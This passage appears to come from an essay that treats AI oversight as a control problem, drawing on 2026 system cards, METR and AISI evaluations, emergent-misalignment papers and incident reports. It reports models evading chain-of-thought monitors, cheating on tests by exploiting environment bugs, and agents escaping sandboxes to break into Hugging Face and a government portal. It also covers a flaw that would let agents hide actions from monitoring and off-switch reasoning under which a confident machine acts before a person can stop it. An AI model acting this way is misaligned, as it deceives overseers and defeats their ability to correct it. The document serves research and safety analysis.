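OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this sensor has got worse. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's system card describes tests in which monitors answered questions about what Astra had done, and OpenAI compared their answers with the truth. Monitors that saw only the reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less. Monitors that saw both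 reasoning and actions usually did worse too, but those that saw only actions did better.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control the form of their reasoning. It gave them ordinary exam questions and a harmless rule for the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. A model that can shape its reasoning to fit such a rule might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

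Some of the evidence is encouraging. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside innocent-looking text. In its sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that saw the whole record caught nearly every attempt, although the everyday monitoring system did not always treat the attempts as urgent. OpenAI's main argument for releasing Astra was that it respects safety restrictions better than Sol. But some of the evidence for this comes from tests that Astra may recognise, so OpenAI is partly relying on one weakened measurement to make up for another.

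Design choices could weaken the sensor further. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass a calculation through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one written word and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, less by Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies might take the approach further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it hasn't established what did. It promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit, which it has not yet published, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries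 over to new situations.

### Better sensors

One alternative is to read the activations directly with a probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to separate transcripts they know to be tests from those they know to be real use. Li and colleagues cite work that used this method to find a signal of evaluation awareness in the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They also cite several studies in which strengthening or removing such signals changed how safely models behaved. Because the signals affect behaviour, a developer could suppress them during a test to get a better idea of what the model does when it believes a task is real.

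This requires much less than a full explanation of the model, but it does require labelled examples. The researchers know which transcripts come from tests, but these may differ from the ones the model believes are tests. If no existing model has a particular dangerous trait, the researchers have no natural examples of it. And if developers trained a model until the probe stopped reacting, they might hide the signal, as happened with written reasoning.

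Overseers could also ask other AI systems for help. Wentworth illustrates a problem with this using the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode. Another claims that the enemy is performing a ceremony to see distant places. The lord knows too little to judge between them, however long they argue. He could try the recipe himself, but he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust.

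An overseer can do better than the lord by first testing her advisers on questions she can already answer. OpenAI did this with monitors in its sabotage tests. It told Astra to carry out a forbidden task, removed the instruction from the record and checked whether the monitors noticed. Engineers calibrate sensors the same way, by applying a known input and checking the reading. The tests give a detection rate only for the kinds of sabotage the testers thought to plant.

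Lang and Forré suggest another use for AI, as a substitute for the missing list of what evaluators care about. A large model's internal features might be rich enough that every human concept is some weighted combination of them, and then nobody would have to specify the combination. But the feedback needed can grow with the number of features, since four pieces can determine the values of four features, while 10,000 unrelated features could require 10,000 pieces. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and haven't tested it.

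A sensor can be useful before anyone has a theory of what it measures. People used thermometers long before they understood heat. They marked the levels for melting ice and boiling water and divided up the space between. Overseers could similarly train hidden faults into models and check which instruments detect them. They would then have good reason to trust those instruments on similar models, but the instruments might fail on different ones. A mercury thermometer, for example, stops working at about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, and someone who had only used one between the melting and boiling points of water would have had no warning of that.

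## Can ignorance about a superhuman system be bounded?

Overseers who have calibrated their instruments on current models still need a limit on how much future models could differ. Engineers would call the range of possibilities within that limit an uncertainty set. The thermostat manufacturer's uncertainty set covered a range of heat losses.

The quantity to limit is less obvious for an AI system. Overseers would want to know how capable the next model could be, how often it might do something unacceptable in untested situations, and how much else could change when developers correct a fault. They would need separate evidence for each, since even a weak model can behave badly, and retraining can change a model that behaves well.

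### How capable is the next model?

The non-profit METR (2026) measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden code that gave away the answer. Sol's measured time horizon depends on how METR scores the attempts in which it cheated.

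| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is nearly six years of full-time work, because discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this limit largely on comparisons with other models. Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

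In January, METR (2026) reported that time horizons had grown exponentially and that the models of 2025 had stayed on trend. METR also found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on trend, with an estimated time horizon of 162 minutes, although the interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes. If progress is this regular, overseers can roughly forecast the next model's time horizon without knowing why the trend exists.

But trends can break. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. According to its May 2026 publication *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over two years, the length would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then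 substantially exceeded both trends. Leaving out any one model had moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI doesn't know whether the two new models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Passing a test also gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, and overseers need an upper bound. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI couldn't tell from the results how much more the model could do.

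### How will it behave where nobody has tested it?

If a model behaves well in 3,000 tests drawn at random from the tasks it will do, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 task in 1,000, even without a theory of how it works. In general, after n tests with no misbehaviour, the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate at that confidence level is about 3/n.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of the model's real tasks are of a kind the testers left out. The test results don't show how it behaves on those tasks, so the lowest upper limit anyone can promise for the overall rate is about 2.1 per cent. Three million more tests of the old kind would lower that limit only to about 2 per cent. To do better, the testers would need to find the missing kind of task or have a reason to think the model behaves the same way on it as on the others.

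Developers do leave important situations out of their tests. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. Its pre-release tests hadn't revealed misbehaviour this serious, and they had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, but it expects that other gaps remain and calls building representative tests an open research problem.

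### How far does a correction spread?

Developers often correct a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this **emergent misalignment**.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in twelve open models. They asked one of the open models to finish a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

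In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got similar results with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to correct a model. But Wang and colleagues point out that people supervising a superhuman model may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. They could then reward bad answers by mistake, and the damage might spread to other subjects.

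A simple calculation shows what kind of limit overseers would need. Suppose they track n faults and correct all of them at once. Each correction removes its own fault exactly, but changes every other fault by up to a fraction ε of the correction's size. After one round, the largest fault is at most ε(n − 1) times the largest one before, so the faults are certain to shrink if

ε(n − 1) < 1.

With ten faults, the overseers can tolerate side effects of up to 11 per cent. With a thousand, they can tolerate only a tenth of 1 per cent, unless the side effects cancel out. This is another use of the small-gain theorem, and like the others it depends on knowing ε.

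The evidence on ε is mixed. Of the twelve open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested, only two showed emergent misalignment in both training runs. It usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training early. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, the last safe stopping point came after the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the task. This suggests that developers can contain the side effect by watching for it.

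However, the two models had the most parameters, apart from an untuned version of one of them. A developer who had surveyed only models below 200 billion parameters would have set the limit too low for the larger ones. The size at which the effect appears may also depend on the training data, because work cited by Wang and colleagues produced strong emergent misalignment in models with only 14 billion parameters.

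A limit on the overall rate of misbehaviour might also miss changes in the kinds of misbehaviour that occur. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. Domingues and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread to other behaviours. Some think the training strengthens a character the model could already play, others that the model infers an intention from the examples, and others that the cause lies in the training process.

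Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation. They found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that is strongest in text by morally dubious characters, and showed that strengthening it made the model misbehave. The pattern became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while their behavioural tests still detected no misbehaviour. It might serve as an early warning, though they note that they already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for. They also reversed the damage by training the model on only 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent.

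In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are less sure about such recoveries. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. Forty good examples seemed to correct the model, and it then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid correction largely disappeared and the second round of bad advice took effect. Overseers who relied on the first result would have credited the good advice with an effect that depended heavily on answer length.

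Attempts to prevent the change can also fail. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to penalise internal signs of misalignment during training. In one, the model got round the penalty by the second pass through the data, and in the other, training found a different way to represent the unwanted trait. The paper reports better results from blocking the relevant directions completely, which still worked after a second pass.

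The side effects aren't arbitrary, though. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict its alignment scores afterward. With enough such data, developers might eventually estimate ε for a new correction, but they would still have to show that the estimate held for a more capable model.

### Where the loop begins

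Even a good limit on ε is no use if the loop starts in the wrong place. The **region of attraction** is the set of starting states from which a closed loop returns to its target. To see how it works, suppose that one number, x, summarises an AI's values and that, with the overseers' routine corrections included,

dx/dt = x − x³.

x moves to 1 from any positive start and to −1 from any negative start. Let 1 stand for acceptable values and −1 for some other goal. The region of attraction of the acceptable values is then every positive number. A start at 0.1 is poor but good enough, while a start at −0.1 leads to the other goal.

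A reader of *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* objected that Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists. The reader said they worry that the first AI will already have the wrong goals, rather than that small errors will grow. They think this AI will comply only because it is too weak to gain anything by resisting, though the reader personally doubted the pessimists' view. In the example, x would start near −1 and the overseers would measure x², which is 1 at both resting points. The system would appear to be on target, so the overseers would have no reason to correct it.

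Even if they suspected the truth, a gentle correction wouldn't help. A steady push of 0.3 moves x from −1 only to −0.79, and x returns to −1 when the push ends. A push of 0.4 moves x to the positive side, where it stays.

Millidge answers that models such as Claude may already start inside the region. Good behaviour is weak evidence for this, but the way models misbehave is more informative. METR found Sol's faults fairly overt and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught them, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice systematic power-seeking. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents of goals beyond the assigned task. These findings favour Millidge's view of present models, though METR warns that fewer visible faults in future could mean that models had learned to hide them. Some evidence also suggests that a good start isn't enough. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments,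 models that began better aligned deteriorated more, although they may only have been more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

Another reader objected that an AI's properties may depend on capability thresholds, so that past trends would be misleading. The same example can show how. Add a pressure c away from good values, which grows with capability:

dx/dt = x − x³ − c.

As c rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the good resting point moves from 1 to 0.95, 0.88 and 0.79. An overseer who measured x perfectly and extended the trend would expect about 0.68 when c reaches 0.4. But the positive resting point disappears once c passes 0.385, and x falls to −1.16. Someone who knew the equation could calculate this threshold, but the measurements of x look smooth until c reaches it.

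Some thresholds are easier to foresee. If a plan has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan succeeds about once in 170 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, nine times in ten. An overseer who counted only completed plans would see a sudden jump that they could have predicted by measuring single steps. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly argues that abilities can appear sudden because the measurements are coarse.

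In the example with c, the system also recovers more slowly from a small disturbance as c nears the threshold. The disturbance takes about 0.5 units of time to fade by two thirds when c is 0, 1.2 when c is 0.3 and 5 when c is 0.38. So overseers can sometimes detect an approaching threshold without a theory of it, by disturbing the system slightly and timing its recovery. But they have to know which disturbance to apply, and a single round of self-improvement might carry the system from well below the threshold to well above it.

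### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to supply a bound is **guaranteed safe AI**, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It needs a *world model*, which describes mathematically how an AI's actions could affect the world, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable outcomes. A *verifier* then checks a proof that what the AI proposes will meet the specification, at least with high enough probability. The world model corresponds to the uncertainty set, and the specification to the safe set. As with a safety filter, nobody has to understand the AI that makes the proposals.

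Dalrymple pursued the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, as the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA quotes his view that good test results aren't enough when the stakes are high. He planned to use general-purpose AI to help build specialised systems for high-risk jobs, with guarantees for the specialised systems. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann recalls that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical fields.

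The programme has since changed direction, cancelling the second phase of its machine-learning work shortly before applications closed (ARIA, 2025). The organisers thought they would probably not have chosen any team, because they expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. They based this expectation on the trend across the last four or five models. The decision therefore relied partly on extrapolating from test results, which the programme was meant to replace with proofs.

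Nora Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it focuses on mathematical tools for assurance and on applying them to cybersecurity. The programme is still awarding money, and its funding page gives 31 October 2026 as the deadline for the current round and says that ARIA expects to support a small number of projects.

The proof applies only to the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important. Then nobody can promise a chance of disaster much below 1 per cent, however good the proof. The approach moves Doyle and colleagues' "leap of faith" from the controller to the world model, which experts can at least examine.

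Whether that helps depends on the job. Software is a favourable case because the code largely determines what a program can do, which may be one reason cybersecurity suits the programme. A superhuman AI that negotiates or gives advice would need a model of how people respond to it, and one that designs its successor would need a model of what self-improvement does to an AI. A reader of Millidge's essay complained that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, and the same complaint applies to a world model that has to describe self-improvement.

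### Limiting what the system can reach

Overseers who can't bound an AI's behaviour might still bound its effects. If a bank limits an AI's spending to £100 a day and someone checks the account every week, the AI can lose at most £700 between checks, whatever its goals and however clever it is.

Communication can have a limit of this kind too. Suppose people write two plans, check that both are acceptable, and let the AI choose. The worst it can do is choose the worse plan. With ten yes-or-no answers it can choose among 1,024 plans, which a patient team could still check. But if it can write a page of advice, there are far too many possible pages to check, and the effect of each depends on who reads it and what they do next.

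A limit on computing resources is less dependable. AISI capped each model at 2.5 million tokens per task, which lowered success rates, but GPT-5.5 still completed five of the six longest tasks every time, and Mythos Preview completed all six. Models can do more with the same number of tokens as they improve, so a token cap doesn't put a fixed limit on their capability.

The barriers must also work. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers believed the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented them all. Isolating an AI is much easier than predicting its behavior, since an engineer can inspect a network connection before switching anything on, but it gets harder if the AI is good at finding mistakes the engineer missed.

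Strict limits also remove much of the reason for building a superhuman system. Someone who wants it to run a company or cure diseases must let it send messages, spend money and direct experiments, and each permission makes the worst case worse. The most useful permissions are often the hardest to bound. A laboratory can cap the number of experiments an AI runs, but if its staff can't tell what an experiment is for, the cap doesn't limit the harm one experiment might do.

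## Can overseers act soon enough, and will the system still respond?

An overseer who has found a fault, and knows which way to push, still needs an input that reaches it. A plant is **controllable** if some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other. Kalman's condition for this mirrors his condition for observability. If the state follows

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ,

where the column B describes how the input u acts on the n numbers in the state, then none of the columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B may be a combination of the others.

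Suppose that two traits of an AI model, a and b, should both be zero, and that one method of retraining shifts them by the same amount:

aₜ₊₁ = 2aₜ + uₜ

bₜ₊₁ = 2bₜ + uₜ

Subtracting one line from the other cancels the input, so the gap between the traits doubles at every step whatever the overseers do. If b grows by a factor of 2.1 instead of 2, the plant passes Kalman's test. But to bring a = 1 and b = −1 back to zero in two steps, the overseers need inputs of about 84 and −172, which are probably larger than they can apply. If they had a second method that acted on b alone, they would need inputs of only −2 from the first method and 4.1 from the second.

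Stopping the model is the overseers' strongest input. It halts every trait at once, and they can use it without knowing which trait is wrong or in which direction. But it doesn't repair anything, and they have to use it in time.

### From the fault to the stop

An overseer's delay has three parts: the time it takes to notice a fault, the time it takes to decide to act, and the time it takes for the action to change what the system does. OpenAI's record in 2026 includes long delays of each kind.

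In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when some of its agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had seen agents getting forbidden internet access by late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, the company took the affected service offline, and on 7 July it resumed the tests. Agents reached the internet the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

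Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests.

Counting from 11 July, detection took eight days and the decision about one. But counting from the alert on 27 June, OpenAI detected a problem before the attack began and took 23 days to stop the tests. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The stop also took time to take full effect. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything using that family of models, but they found and shut down one more version on 29 July. They also had to remove 22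 administrator accounts that the models had created, which would have remained after the models were shut down.

Other faults took longer to discover and report. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The company learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

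OpenAI set itself faster targets in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a critical boundary had likely been breached, its teams then had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false or pause the activity. In September, a research model found a way past the internet restrictions on its training. The monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as intended. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, after some confusion about whether they should.

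OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models. *Control Room* promises that the system will halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and will also halt it if the system itself fails. The model doesn't have to cooperate, because the software that runs it checks for permission before producing more output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only once a person or monitor has decided to stop the job, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results. If OpenAI meets all its targets, the whole loop takes about an hour from when a concern surfaces, nearly all of it spent raising the alert and deciding what to do.

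Overseers would need to let a machine make the decision to shorten it much further. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a car's fuel injection, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. Engineers control it by setting strict limits beforehand and enforcing them automatically. This is possible because they can describe every relevant situation, which nobody can do for an AI system with an open-ended job. Overseers who want an automatic stop therefore have to either know more in advance about which behaviour should trigger it or accept many false alarms.

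The effect of an hour's delay depends on how fast faults grow. By the delay formula given earlier, the error that overseers can tolerate in their model of the plant halves each time the delay lengthens by one doubling time. If misalignment doubled every day, overseers could tolerate an error of 97 per cent with a one-hour delay, but only 0.2 per cent with a nine-day delay. If it doubled every ten minutes, they could tolerate only 1.6 per cent with a one-hour delay. However, nobody has measured a growth rate for misalignment or shown that it grows exponentially, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.

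### Pausing between rounds

Proponents of the feedback reply point out that developers can stop training between steps, whereas nobody can pause an unstable aircraft in mid-air. A model's weights don't change while training is stopped, so an inspection could take a month without giving a fault time to grow. The delay that matters would be the amount of training between inspections.

AI companies paused training several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street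 Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and the company fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. A pause between rounds is supposed to work this way, but three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times describes one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't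 verified this.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that on 30 November Dario Amodei disclosed a delay at Anthropic. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He adds that no incident prompted the delay.

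Amodei also described a rule that resembles a pause between rounds of self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes future models more capable. He wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay or the rule, that the company decides what counts as safety work, and that it kept shipping products. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because its share prospectus mentioned the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

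Competition limits how long anyone can wait. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks. OpenAI made a similar complaint on the same day. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's proposals, describes the company's claim that it lost ground by pausing and had no way of knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards before a model crosses each threshold. For the first threshold, it suggests judging whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce these requirements.

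Pausing training also doesn't stop models that have already been released. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day because it ran the model itself, but a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems do more of the research, the plant speeds up. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The figure is a share of the work, so it doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

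Suppose that developing each new model takes 60 days and inspecting it takes 14. A company that skipped the inspection would produce models 1.2 times as fast. If AI systems cut development to 6 days and inspection still took 14, skipping it would let the company produce models 3.3 times as fast. So the temptation to skip inspections grows as research gets faster, unless inspections speed up too. Overseers could use AI systems to speed them up, but they would then need grounds for trusting those systems.

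### Why would a machine let people switch it off?

So far the delays have come from people and their tools, but a capable AI might add to them by resisting correction. The **off-switch game**, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2016, shows when a machine has a reason not to resist.

The machine's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. Suppose it assigns a 60 per cent chance to the action being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting her decide is worth 6 on average if she knows what she wants and blocks the action only when it is bad. The machine does better by letting her switch it off because her decision reflects information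 it lacks.

The gain from deferring shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9. If it is completely sure, it gains nothing by deferring.

People also make mistakes. Let p be the machine's probability that the action is good, and e the chance that the person decides wrongly. Then

value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1),

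value of deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

Deferring is better for the machine than acting only if her error rate, e, is lower than 1 − p, the machine's estimate of the chance that it would be wrong to act. If p is 99 per cent and e is 5 per cent, deferring is worth 9.4, which is less than acting is worth, so the machine does better by acting before she can stop it.

This result is discouraging for the oversight of superhuman systems. As a machine learns more about what people want, 1 − p falls, while people's error rate may stay the same. The machine might also be overconfident. If it estimates p at 99 per cent when only 60 per cent of such actions are good, it will override her and get 2 on average, whereas deferring would have got 5.5.

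The game also assumes that the machine's only aim is to satisfy the person. A machine with a different aim, such as a high score on a test, could do worse if switched off and learn nothing from the person's decision that helps it achieve that aim. The off-switch game therefore describes a possible design for a machine and doesn't predict how existing models will behave.

### Can careful iteration make a system corrigible?

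Researchers call a system **corrigible** if it lets people correct it or shut it down, even when it is confident that they are wrong. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms asks whether developers could start with a roughly corrigible system and improve it step by step. Harms thinks this would probably fail, and Wentworth is sure it would.

Harms imagines Yunna, an AI from his novel *Red Heart*, who works like a team of a thousand very clever and fast people. Her overseers can read her thoughts and control how many copies of her run. They have trained her to shut down on request and to report any copy that suggests scheming. The training examples contained mistakes, so she has learned a slightly wrong idea of corrigibility. She behaves well in situations like those in her training but might not in others.

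Harms groups the ways this could go wrong into three and guesses the chance that each proves fatal: 25 per cent for a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent for deception or hidden problems, and 70 per cent for confusion about what corrigibility is. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. He offers this as thinking out loud. Without independence, the same guesses are consistent with any chance from zero to 30 per cent, depending on how much the dangers overlap.

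He hopes that a roughly corrigible system would help people correct it by searching its mind for faults and reporting them. He also thinks corrigibility is a simpler target than human values, and that people can check philosophical progress without letting the AI persuade them, for instance by having other programs paraphrase its arguments first. To the worry that the AI would kill its overseers before they finished, he answers that killing them is also a behaviour, and that they would have trained the AI to behave corrigibly in exactly the setting where they work on it. In control terms, he is betting that the system starts inside the region of attraction.

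A critic in the discussion, apparently Wentworth, objects to inferring Yunna's thoughts from her behaviour. Training can reward her for producing text that sounds like a search for her own faults, but not for the search itself, which is hard to verify and may be harder to do than to fake. Harms compares her to an algebra student. One right answer proves little, but if the student passes harder and more varied tests with nobody else in the room, we may at some point conclude that she knows algebra.

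The critic thinks this habit of mind fails in practice. People who measure something easy in order to learn about something hard usually misunderstand how the two are connected, so it is "a coinflip whether they'd even update in the correct direction". In the critic's view, fields that make a lot of progress have some way of avoiding this kind of problem, such as enough customers who can recognise a bad product, while those without one mostly get stuck or fake their progress.

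If the critic is right, overseers don't know whether their corrections push in the right direction, and no fixed linear controller works when that sign is unknown. But a 50% chance of getting the direction right seems too pessimistic for faults that researchers can plant to calibrate their instruments. It is a fairer estimate for faults nobody has thought of. Harms's overseers would also have to keep getting the direction right as Yunna improved, and some of the evidence about what to change would come from Yunna herself.
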